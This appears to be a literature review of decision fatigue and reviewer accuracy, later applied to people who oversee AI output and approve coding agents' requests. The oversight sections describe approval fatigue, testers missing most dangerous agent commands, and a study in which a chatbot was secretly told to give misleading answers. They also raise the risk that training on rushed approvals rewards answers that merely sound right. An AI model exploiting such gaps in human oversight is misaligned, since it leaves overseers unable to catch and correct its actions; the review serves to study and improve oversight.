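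Testing these predictions required nurses who had been on shift for different lengths of time but took the same kinds of call. The morning and afternoon shifts overlapped in the early afternoon, when nurses on the morning shift had been at work for an average of 6.5 hours and had taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had been at work for 0.6 hours and had taken about four. Both groups received calls from the same queue, and the same nurses worked morning shifts on some days and afternoon shifts on others. The comparison used 9,648 calls.

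The other comparison covered 4,940 calls around breaks of 8 to 40 minutes. Andersson and colleagues included a break only if the nurse had taken at least five calls in quick succession both before and after it. If a break restored careful judgement, nurses should have chosen their defaults less often and given lower ratings afterwards.

Neither prediction came true. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 or a d above 0 means the nurses who had worked longer, or were about to take a break, moved in the predicted direction. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data were with no effect than with an effect in that direction.

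| Comparison | Outcome | Difference (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 hours against 0.6 hours | Choosing the default | Odds ratio 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
| 6.5 hours against 0.6 hours | Urgency rating | d = 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) | 22 |
| Before a break against after | Choosing the default | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |
| Before a break against after | Urgency rating | d = −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | 48 |

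The nurses were also no more likely to consult a colleague or an outside expert after working longer. Their calls were very slightly shorter late in a shift and very slightly longer before a break.

The Bayes factors make the case against any effect look stronger than it is. A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the rival hypothesis predicts. For the overlapping shifts, Andersson and colleagues compared "no effect" with a hypothesis that allowed for effects far bigger than a five-point scale could produce. A small effect fits that hypothesis poorly, so the comparison favours "no effect". If the rival hypothesis had instead predicted effects of around d = 0.2, the size the researchers were looking for, the urgency result for the overlapping shifts would have favoured neither hypothesis by much. The two results around breaks would still have counted clearly against an effect.

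The intervals rule out the effect that Andersson and colleagues designed the study to detect, which was half the size of the one in the surgery study. At the top of the interval for the overlapping shifts, the longer-serving nurses would have rated about one call in seven a step higher. The best estimate is about one in fourteen, which is close to nothing, but the data can't exclude a small increase in ratings.

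### The trend that looked like fatigue

Andersson and colleagues could have published the opposite conclusion if they had tracked ratings by time of day. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. This rise was in the direction the researchers had predicted, and the earlier data used to plan the study had shown a similar one. Many published studies of decision fatigue rely on this kind of pattern.

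They didn't trust it, because people call about different problems at different hours. When the local clinic is open, someone with a mild complaint can go there instead of phoning. At night, people with mild complaints are more likely to wait until morning, so serious cases probably make up more of the calls. Counting calls since the start of the shift doesn't solve the problem, because a nurse's twentieth call usually comes later in the day than the second. The overlapping shifts solve it by making it possible to compare tired and fresh nurses within the same half-hour periods.

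In the distorted trend, the odds of the highest rating rose by about 38% between eight in the morning and six in the evening. That is over four times the rise in the odds of an antibiotic prescription after 15 more patients in Maier and colleagues' study. Adjusting for a patient's age and sex may remove some of this kind of distortion, but researchers can't adjust for factors missing from the records.

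### Do the two sets of results really conflict?

Most studies that support decision fatigue have the same two weaknesses. The cases late in the day may differ from those early on, and the researchers could choose among many definitions of fatigue and of the easy option. A large sample fixes neither problem. With data on two million visits, researchers can measure a trend precisely but still can't tell whether tired doctors or different patients caused it. Andersson and colleagues dealt with both problems, so their study deserves more weight than any single study on the other side, and probably more than several together.

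Andersson and colleagues' study doesn't refute all of the reported effects, though, because some are too small for it to have detected. The two groups of nurses differed by about 21 calls. Over 21 patients, the antibiotic effect in Maier and colleagues' study would grow to an odds ratio of about 1.13, which is within the range consistent with Andersson and colleagues' data on defaults. The falls in prescriptions for statins and osteoporosis drugs would be equivalent to odds ratios of about 1.4 and 1.5, which are outside that range. The comparison is rough because the decisions are different, but it suggests that fatigue might contribute to the antibiotic trend and that something else may have contributed to the larger ones.

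Other effects may be too specific to their tasks to show up in the nurses' ratings. A tired doctor who forgets to bring up statins has failed to start a task that nobody asked for. A helpline nurse can rarely make that mistake, because the caller raises the problem and the nurse has to give a rating. The nurses also used a support system that guided them through the caller's symptoms. Prompts may help a tired person ask the right questions, which they might not think of unaided. Andersson and colleagues didn't have data on how the nurses used the system.

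The test of fatigue 6.5 hours into the shift was also weaker than it sounds. A normal shift included a half-hour lunch and one or two shorter breaks, so most of the morning nurses had probably rested at least once before researchers compared them with the afternoon nurses. Their continuous time on task was therefore much shorter than 6.5 hours. The comparison around breaks should have detected any fatigue that a short rest relieves, but the researchers had to infer breaks from gaps between calls, and nurses may have spent some of those gaps on paperwork.

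Neither prediction was about accuracy. A tired nurse could rate some calls too high and others too low without changing the average rating. Such random errors should make a nurse choose the default slightly less often, so a test for more frequent defaults would miss them. The English breast-screening trial is more reassuring about accuracy, because its readers recalled fewer women as a batch went on but found about as many cancers.

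The analysts are the main exception, since their later forecasts were measurably worse. Their work is also closer to checking a long AI answer than a nurse's seven-minute call is. An analyst has to gather figures, build a forecast and decide when to stop, and can save a lot of effort by copying a number that is already on the screen. A patient on the line will notice if a nurse stops paying attention, but nothing interrupts a reviewer who skims a long proof and marks it sound.

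## What happens to people who review AI output for hours?

Jobs that involve reviewing AI output differ in how much deliberate thinking they need. Raters compare a model's answers so that developers can train it to give answers people prefer. A rater can often tell at a glance which answer reads better, but needs Type 2 thinking to check its arithmetic. Content moderators decide whether posts break a rule, often after software has flagged them. An experienced moderator recognises obvious cases without effort. Irony and quotation take more thought, because the moderator has to keep the rule in mind while working out what the writer meant.

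Checking code or a long document usually takes more deliberation because the reviewer has to follow reasoning they didn't do themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that such output often has no single correct version to compare it with.

Their main concern is AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. Many stop to ask for the user's permission. To answer well, the user has to know what the agent is trying to do, remember what it has already done and foresee what the next step might damage. This takes working memory, but the user can click "approve" without doing any of it.

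Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues summarise it as requiring that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, intervene, and disregard, override or reverse what the system has done. Overseers must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules like these barely address whether people can realistically do all this at every decision. In Norman Mackworth's wartime research, urging people to pay attention didn't help, which gives some reason to doubt that they can.

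### Does accuracy fall during a session?

One recent study reports that people became much less accurate at detecting fake news within half an hour. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, showed 504 people fragments of news, some written by people and some by seven language models. For each fragment, participants used one slider to judge whether a human or a machine had written it, and another to judge whether the news was real or fake. Their accuracy at detecting fake news fell from 71.2% over the first ten fragments to 60.9% over fragments 21 to 30, while their accuracy at detecting AI authorship stayed near 56%.

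Loth and colleagues suggest that judging content takes more mental effort than judging authorship, so content judgements get worse first when people tire. That is possible, but people were only 56% accurate on authorship, and guessing would give about 50%, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

The bigger problem is that most participants left early. The 504 people made only 2,438 judgements, an average of fewer than five each. If everyone made at least one, no more than 96 people can have reached the 21st fragment. The second figure therefore describes only the minority who kept going, whereas the first describes nearly everybody. Suppose half the participants detect 81% of fakes and the other half 61%, for an average of 71%. If only the weaker half carry on, the average falls to 61% although nobody has got worse. Dropout could also hide a decline, if the keenest participants stayed.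 Loth and colleagues call the result exploratory and say that a proper test would have to account for dropout and for differences between people.

Even if the same people did get worse, their criterion may have shifted while their sensitivity stayed the same. Loth and colleagues don't report how judgements of real stories changed over the session, so we can't tell whether criterion or sensitivity changed. The median judgement took 34 seconds, so 30 fragments would take about 17 minutes. That is long enough for a vigilance decrement or boredom, but only a small part of a working day.

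Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, found no change in judges' choices over a session. The 251 judges saw pairs of short opinion pieces about remote work and chose the one they thought a human had written. Both writers in each pair had access to the same chatbot, but one had been warned that an AI detector would scan the result. Judges chose the unwarned writer's piece 45.9% of the time, slightly but reliably less than half. The rate was 45.87% in the first third of each judge's session, 45.74% in the middle third and 46.03% in the last.

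The test was too weak for these flat numbers to show much. The judges averaged only eight pairs each, and their preference for the warned writers was so slight that losing it completely would have raised the figure by only about four points, to 50%. With some 666 judgements in each third, the margin of error on the difference between the first and last thirds is about five points either way, even if we treat every judgement as independent. The study could easily have missed a complete loss of the preference. Also, since both writers had the chatbot, a judge's choice was not right or wrong in the way that a reviewer's verdict is.

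### Labels that drift

Annotators, who label examples for training and testing AI models, often work through long lists of similar items. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) had 908 people in the United States label batches of 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, a task close to content moderation. The 50th tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled "hate speech", and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive language".

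Both labels became rarer over a batch, which doesn't fit a drift towards the most frequent answer. At the start, people labelled about three in ten tweets hateful and six in ten offensive, so if tired annotators had given their most frequent answer more often, "hate speech" would have become rarer but "offensive" more common. Fatigue could still explain the decline if "no" is the easy answer for someone who isn't looking closely. But people may also have become used to the material, so that a mild insult seemed milder after forty worse ones.

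Beck and colleagues think fatigue or boredom may be responsible but say they can't test the cause with their data. There is a hint in two versions of the task where people went through all 50 tweets for one label and then the same 50 for the other. Tiredness should make labels rarer on the second pass. "Offensive" did start lower when it came second, at about 55% instead of 60%, but "hate speech" started at about 35% when it came second and 34% when it came first.

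The order effect is also less certain than it looks. Each tweet kept the same position for everyone who labelled it, usually about 15 people. If milder tweets happened to fall late in their batches, all of those labels would reflect that. Beck and colleagues also appear to have calculated their margins of error as if the 44,550 labels were independent, which would make the margins too narrow.

Agreement between annotators can also fall over weeks. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

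The students also gave the same label several times in a row more often. Their average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, which Abdulmumin and colleagues read as a sign of working on autopilot. But runs also arise by chance. In the finished dataset, 15% of tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If labels in those proportions came in random order, the average run would be

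1 / (1 − 0.15² − 0.42² − 0.43²) = 1.6

so the late runs were only a little longer than chance would produce. A change in the mix of tweets could account for some of the difference.

Agreement depended much more on when the students worked. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within the same minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Labelling was more spread out over time in the later batches, and Abdulmumin and colleagues point to university deadlines as a likely reason. The near-perfect agreement within a minute might also mean that the students sometimes sat together and talked, although they couldn't see each other's labels in the software.

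The students' median time per label fell from about 20 seconds to under 9. Agreement dropped most sharply after their speed had levelled off, which suggests that haste didn't cause the disagreement. These changes happened over months, between March and May, so they can't show what six hours of labelling does to someone. Three people can also agree on the wrong label, so agreement doesn't measure accuracy.

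Giving people the same item twice is a more direct check on drift, because it shows whether the judge has changed or only the material. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two annotators label examples of a rhetorical contrast in research papers as annoying or not, and repeated 80 items without warning. The annotators gave the same label both times to 61 and 67 of these items, and they switched to "annoying" about as often as they switched away from it. One annotator used that label at a steady rate after the first fifth of the items. The other used it more in the second batch, which they labelled on a different day, but at a steady rate within each batch. Two people's judgements of annoyance are a small basis for any conclusion about fatigue.

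### Approving an agent's requests

Many people who work with coding agents believe that constant permission requests wear down their attention. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as approval fatigue, in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop looking closely at what they are approving.

Users approve 97% of the agent's requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The company takes this as a sign that approval can become a habit, but adds that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If 97% of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, but so would someone who refused 3% at random and caught only 3% of the dangerous ones. The approval rate alone therefore can't distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones. Because it combines all requests, it also can't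 show whether people get worse during a session.

Hyrax, a software vendor's blog, reports from Anthropic's data that users reject 39% of an AI agent's plans, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual requests. Users may also reject a plan because it made them realise they wanted something else. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users more often let the agent work without approving each step, but also interrupted it more, so people who have stopped reading every request may still be watching for trouble.

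Anthropic also tested whether people catch dangerous commands, which is much more informative than how often they click "approve". According to Hyrax, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions went on, so most of the commands were recognisable as dangerous, at least to software built for the purpose.

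If those figures are right, this is the most direct evidence in this field that people miss more as they go on reviewing. But it is second-hand, and Anthropic was arguing for letting the classifier take over most approvals. The decline may be a low-prevalence effect, if testers learned how rare dangerous commands were. To distinguish this from a loss of sensitivity, we would need to know how often they blocked safe commands early and late. We would also need to know whether the same testers contributed to both figures. And a programmer can get through 50 requests in a few minutes, well before they would expect to be mentally exhausted.

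Most of the misses were unrelated to the length of the session. Testers let through about 83 of every 100 dangerous commands early on and about 95 later. Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, restoring testers to their early performance would prevent only about 12 of those 95 misses.

### "AI brain fry"

Researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time workers in the United States about exhaustion from AI, which the researchers called "AI brain fry". According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it. Some described a buzzing feeling, mental fog or headaches.

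The question was whether respondents had ever had mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity, so one bad afternoon would be enough for a yes. Respondents also had to identify the cause of their fatigue, which is hard when the same afternoon included meetings and a deadline.

In *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that workers whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight put in 14% more mental effort and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People who oversee AI closely may have more demanding jobs to begin with, so we can't tell how much of this the oversight caused. Some workers also said they made more small mistakes, but this was their own impression.

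The survey is reasonable evidence that many people find this work tiring, which matters in itself, but it doesn't show that they catch fewer errors. In the six-hour experiment in Paris, people felt steadily more tired but their accuracy fell only slightly.

### Mistakes that fresh reviewers make too

Fatigue may not be the reason a reviewer accepts a wrong AI answer late in the day, since the same reviewer might have accepted it in the morning. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers made just over 7,000 annotations, some with labels suggested by a language model. They did about 17 each on average, so they had little time to tire. The suggestions still strongly shifted their labels towards the model's and made them more confident in their work.

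The suggestions didn't make people faster, which is surprising if people were accepting them to save effort. They may have thought about each item for as long as before, but started from the model's answer. The tasks were subjective, so agreeing with the model wasn't necessarily a mistake, but it does make the labels a poor test of the model. When the researchers scored the model against these labels, its results for some labels rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

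Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used questions with right answers. In their first study, 359 people answered seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem; 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short explanation.

| Condition | Correct answers |
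|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot gives the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot gives the wrong answer | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they adopted it 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. There were only seven puzzles, so hours of work can't explain these results.

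Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or deliberation. They distinguish it from automation bias, which they treat as a tendency to make particular errors, whereas someone who surrenders stops deliberating altogether. They also propose adding AI to dual-process theory as a "System 3" outside the brain.

The 79.8% figure makes the damage look greater than it was. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones people tend to give anyway, and those working alone already got more than half the puzzles wrong. People took a wrong answer from the chatbot on about 42% of the puzzles where it was faulty (0.528 × 0.798), but their accuracy on those puzzles was only 14 points lower than without it. On a rough estimate, a third of the wrong answers they adopted replaced right ones, and the rest mostly replaced other mistakes.

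It is also hard to tell from people's answers whether they had stopped thinking. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected its advice on 20% of the puzzles where it was wrong and 7% of those where it was right, so some of them were checking. Others may have read the chatbot's explanation, thought about it and found it convincing. De Neys's model allows for a less drastic explanation than adding a third system. A confident answer with a reason attached could strengthen one intuition so much that the person feels too little uncertainty to start deliberating.

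Unlike these participants, a professional reviewer is employed to find errors, which should help. In a later study by Shaw and Nave, paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done may have weakened the effect, but didn't remove it. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

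Fluent prose can mislead reviewers even when they aren't tired. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a chatbot's polished style, or the presence of citations, as a sign that its answer was accurate. That shortcut made more sense when only careful writers could produce clear, well-organised text.

Readers can't reliably tell from a text's polish who wrote it, either. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 recent studies in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants, there was no convincing evidence that people did better than chance, while six, with 916 participants, reported that people could tell the difference. Some evaluators of application statements and academic manuscripts mistook AI-written documents for human work and rated them as better. Ramos concludes that people should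 stop treating good writing as evidence of quality. These studies tested judgements about authorship, but someone who can't tell who wrote an argument may still see that it doesn't follow.

### Does overseeing AI wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because using AI systems for a long time weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. This is a stronger claim than most writers on the subject make, and the steps in the argument rest on different kinds of evidence.

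| Step | Main evidence | Does it measure fatigue over hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated requests make people stop paying attention | Anthropic's engineering post, a working paper, an anonymous website and research on people supervising several unmanned vehicles | Mostly not; the vehicle research concerns boredom and distraction |
| Long use of AI erodes skill and critical thinking | Studies of doctors and of people who use AI at work or for writing | No; they concern lost practice or reduced engagement |
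| People accept wrong suggestions and trust misleading cues | Experiments on automation bias, anchoring and fluent answers | No; these can affect the first item |
| People lose track of what the system is doing | Research on automation, and users' own accounts | No; people can lose track because they are not taking part |

Most of the argument therefore doesn't depend on fatigue. "Extended use" can mean an afternoon or a year, and the effects differ. A doctor who has relied on AI for months may be worse at spotting growths in the bowel without it, and rest won't restore that skill. A programmer who has answered requests all morning may have lost no skill but may need a break. We can't judge how serious fatigue is from evidence of skill loss.

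The argument about skill is the stronger one. It comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The better an automated system works, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. This applies to a reviewer who used to write code and now only approves it, whether or not reviewing is tiring.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and its user has to follow a plan as it unfolds. That explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. The experienced users who interrupted their agents more often may have been learning which moments needed their attention.

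Mitchell and colleagues also worry about training models on users' approvals. A tired overseer might accept any explanation that reads well. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and these make the next overseer less likely to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and haven't shown that it is happening.

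Whether tired raters lead a developer to train a model to sound right instead of being right depends partly on the kind of mistakes the raters make. If they marked answers at random, their mistakes would tend to cancel out as the developer collected more ratings. But if they favoured polished answers, more ratings would only make that bias more consistent. Fresh raters can also favour polished answers, so the same problem could arise even if none of the raters were tired.

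## What keeps long review accurate?

The right remedy depends on what has gone wrong. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* sets out the usual contrast, in which people need rest if their attention has run down, but something more engaging if the work is monotonous. Neither remedy would help a reviewer who has stopped looking for errors because they are rare, or one who has accepted the machine's answers since the first item.

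Two lists cover most of the remedies. Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that overseeing AI wears out the overseer, list about two dozen for people who supervise AI agents. In *An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects*, Soukup, Lamb and colleagues (2019) list remedies for hospital teams that meet to decide on cancer treatment. Those meetings can last five hours, and the teams often discuss each patient for less than two minutes. Mitchell and colleagues ran no trials, and Soukup and colleagues knew of no study that had tested their remedies in cancer meetings.

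The last column of the table marks the remedies that have some evidence from people reviewing AI output. Research on this kind of work is new and scattered, so trials of the others may also exist.

| Remedy | Inventory | Assumed problem | Evidence from AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks | Both | Tiredness | |
| Rotation and shifts | Agents | Tiredness or boredom | |
| Food and drink | Cancer teams | Lack of fuel or motivation | |
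| Rewards and self-monitoring | Both | Lack of motivation | Partial: pay and feedback, with a chatbot's puzzle answers |
| Hard cases first | Cancer teams | Capacity that runs down | |
| Second reader | Agents | Misses that differ between people | Indirect: AI-made video ads |
| Planted errors | Agents | Unnoticed decline, or rare errors | As a measure only: dangerous commands from an agent |
| Set questions | Agents | Failure to start deliberating | One reviewer of video ads |
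| Judging first | Agents | Being led by the machine | Indirect: video ads |
| AI flags | Agents | Errors that people overlook | Video ads |

### Breaks

The largest study of breaks analysed four years of test results for all children in Denmark's public schools (Sievertsen, Gino and Piovesan, 2016, *Cognitive fatigue influences students' performance on standardized tests*). The class timetable and the availability of computers determined when children took a test, so the strongest pupils couldn't choose to take it in the morning. Scores fell by 0.9% of a standard deviation for every hour later in the day, and a break of 20 to 30 minutes raised them by 1.7% of a standard deviation.

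These effects are tiny. Six hours of decline would take an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 48th, and one break would make up for about two hours of that decline. The hourly decline also doesn't separate time on task from time of day. The gain after a break is better evidence of fatigue, though children may also eat and run around then. Other papers by Gino have faced allegations of falsified data. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors record who handled the data in their joint papers, Sievertsen states that Gino never had access to this paper's raw data and took no part in the analysis.

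Short breaks improve how people feel more reliably than how they perform. *Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined 22 samples, with 2,335 people in total, from studies of breaks of up to ten minutes. Breaks made people feel more vigorous (d = 0.36) and less fatigued (d = 0.35). The effect on performance was 0.16 (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.37). After cognitive tasks, which are the closest to reviewing, it was −0.09 (−0.39 to 0.20).

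Longer breaks were associated with better performance, and Albulescu and colleagues suggest that people may need more than ten minutes to recover from very demanding work. But the three shortest breaks, of 8 to 10 seconds, were all in memory experiments, so the effect of break length is hard to separate from the effect of the kind of task.

Other studies also found that breaks improved how people felt but not how well they performed. Soukup and colleagues cite a simulated six-hour flight in which hourly breaks made 14 crew members feel more alert but did not improve their scores on a vigilance test. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* reports a study in which airport screeners examined X-ray images of bags for an hour. Those who took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes felt less distressed than those who worked straight through, but performed no better. Neither group got worse over the hour,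 so there was no decline for the breaks to reverse.

When performance has declined, a break may not fully restore it. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, people's sensitivity in the ten minutes after a break was still lower than in their first ten minutes. *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement* cites earlier evidence that gains after a break soon fade. Reviewers will probably say that breaks help if their employer asks. Their comfort is a good reason to provide breaks, but it doesn't show that breaks help them catch more errors.

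### Shorter sessions, rotation and caps

European rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray image review, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images, according to the newsletter of CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) report in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* that the limit didn't come from research on baggage screening. An airport security expert told them it probably came from studies of vigilance.

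Buser and colleagues tested a longer limit on screening sessions at an international airport for four months. They randomly assigned screeners to work for up to 60 minutes or for the usual 20, and analysed results from 22 screeners in the 60-minute group and 19 in the 20-minute group. They measured how many weapons and bombs the screeners caught when software inserted pictures of these threats into images of passengers' bags. In the 60-minute group, the share of threats caught fell over time only when screeners were handling many bags per minute. Buser and colleagues recommend considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes.

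The screeners could stop early if they felt tired, and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes. The results from late in the hour therefore come from sessions in which people felt able to continue. Those results are weak evidence for making everyone work for an hour, but better evidence for letting people decide when to stop. Buser and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues in which novices did equally well over an hour whether their breaks were fixed or taken whenever they liked.

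Pace may matter more than session length. Buser and colleagues cite a study by Meuter and Lacherez in which baggage screeners' hit rate stayed steady at a slow pace. Above 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, so misses more than doubled. Busy periods might also bring different bags or more distractions, so pace may not explain the whole drop.

A cap on volume should therefore help only if it gives reviewers more time for each answer. Someone who checks 100 answers in six hours has 3.6 minutes for each. Cutting the quota to 80 raises that to 4.5 minutes, but only if the reviewer still works the full six hours.

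Rotation could relieve boredom as well as fatigue. The airport study can't separate the two, because screeners who left the X-ray images either took a break or moved to another job. Mitchell and colleagues suggest alternating between work with and without AI, which might also preserve skill. Soukup and colleagues propose discussing complex cases at the start of a meeting and right after a break. An employer who tried this would have to compare cases of equal difficulty, because leaving the easy cases until late in the day would make late results look better.

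### A second reader

A second reader is most useful when the two readers miss different things. Suppose each of two tired reviewers misses 40 of 100 flawed answers. If their misses are unrelated, the second catches 24 of the 40 that the first let through, and 16 remain. But if both pass whatever looks tidy, they will tend to miss the same answers. The share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

where m is the share each reviewer misses and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. With m at 0.4 and ρ at 0.5, 28 flawed answers get through. If ρ is 1, all 40 do, and the second reader has added nothing.

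Rest would help by lowering m. Giving the readers different methods might lower ρ, for instance if one follows the argument and the other recomputes the totals. Adding a second reader also produces more false alarms. If each reader wrongly flags 16% of sound answers and their mistakes are unrelated, 29% of sound answers will be flagged by at least one of them.

Evidence on second readers is mixed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite one study in which pairing people reduced misses of rare targets and another in which it didn't. In the English breast-screening trial, having the two readers review cases in opposite orders made no difference, but their performance barely declined to begin with.

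The closest evidence from AI output concerns short video ads. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026), five reviewers checked 120 AI-made ads against photos and descriptions of the real products. AI models called judges had already flagged possible faults. Among scenes that several people reviewed, only one reviewer marked the fault in 26 of the 29 cases where the judge had flagged nothing wrong with the product, compared with 30 of the 260 cases where it had flagged the product.

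Faults that only one reviewer marked may have been real ones that others missed, in which case a second reader would be valuable, or they may have been false alarms. Reviewers agreed closely on the flagged faults, but they may have recognised real faults or just followed the same machine, which would mean their verdicts weren't independent.

### Planting known errors

An employer can measure what reviewers miss by planting answers with known errors in the queue. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries. Airports have long done something similar with software that inserts fake threats into images of bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. Screeners who report a threat learn immediately whether it was a test.

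Estimating one person's performance reliably takes many planted items. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). They found that about 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as screeners caught fewer than 90% of them on average. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. They advise a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for the individual.

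With k times as many items, a reliability of r becomes

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The table applies this formula to a reviewer who checks 100 answers a day, three of them planted. This assumes that planted errors in text work about as well as planted threats in bags.

| Reliability | Planted errors needed | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 33 |
| 0.8 | about 170 | 57 |
| 0.9 | about 390 | 129 |

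Planted errors are a poor way to decide whether a reviewer needs a break this afternoon, which is one use Mitchell and colleagues suggest. A reviewer who normally catches 80% of errors misses one in five even when fresh, so a miss is weak evidence of fatigue. Even with 100 planted errors, the estimate is imprecise. If the reviewer catches 80 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their hit rate is about 72% to 88%.

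Measuring a whole team is easier. An employer needs about 290 planted errors in each half of the day to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share caught from 80% in the morning to 70% in the afternoon. Twenty reviewers who each see three planted errors a day would reach the total of 580 in about ten working days.

The employer should also plant answers known to be sound. Suppose the team catches 80% of planted errors and wrongly flags 10% of the sound answers in the morning, then catches 70% and wrongly flags 5% in the afternoon. Sensitivity (d′) is about 2.1 in the morning and 2.2 in the afternoon, while the criterion (c) rises from 0.22 to 0.56. Only the criterion has clearly changed, but if the employer had planted only errors, the drop from 80% to 70% would have looked like a loss of ability.

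The planted errors also have to be realistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that planted threats sometimes look artificial. Even so, Buser and colleagues (2025) found that a screener's score on planted threats predicted how well they detected real items that testers tried to smuggle through the checkpoint.

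Planting errors can help reviewers miss fewer of them, because errors then seem more common. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays of Ls for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of the displays. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and showed students where it was after they answered. Those students found more of the Ts in the original displays, without reporting more Ts that weren't there. Later experiments suggested that the gain came from seeing targets more often and not from feedback alone.

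The extra displays raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%, a much larger change than airports make. Suppose 5% of the answers a reviewer checks are flawed, and an employer adds three planted errors per 100 answers, raising the flawed share to 7.8%. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who wants to be right as often as possible, the best criterion falls from 1.47 to 1.23. The reviewer would then catch 41% of flawed answers instead of 32%, and wrongly flag 1.3% of sound ones instead of 0.7%. The benefit could be smaller if the planted errors differ in kind from the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had people look for two different letters, planting one did little to help them find the other. Planted arithmetic mistakes may therefore do little to help reviewers notice invented references.

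### Set questions and judging first

Checklists and forced justification are based on the assumption that reviewers could find an error if prompted to look. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at important moments. Soukup and colleagues cite a study in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when they deliberately reanalysed a case's findings. But justification can backfire if people use it to build a case for their first answer, so asking what could be wrong seems safer than asking why the answer is right.

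Making people search more thoroughly is hard. Becker and colleagues describe experiments in which an eye tracker acted as a kind of automatic checklist, showing people which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at. People searched no more thoroughly and missed just as many rare targets. Making them wait before answering didn't solve the problem either.

Rarity no longer made people miss more targets when researchers asked them to pick the item that looked most like the target, instead of asking whether a target was present. But people then had to pick something from every picture, including the many with no target. When another team added a second question, asking whether the chosen item really was a target, the misses returned. This suggests asking reviewers to pick the most doubtful step in every answer and having someone else or software check it, though nobody in these experiments was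 reviewing text.

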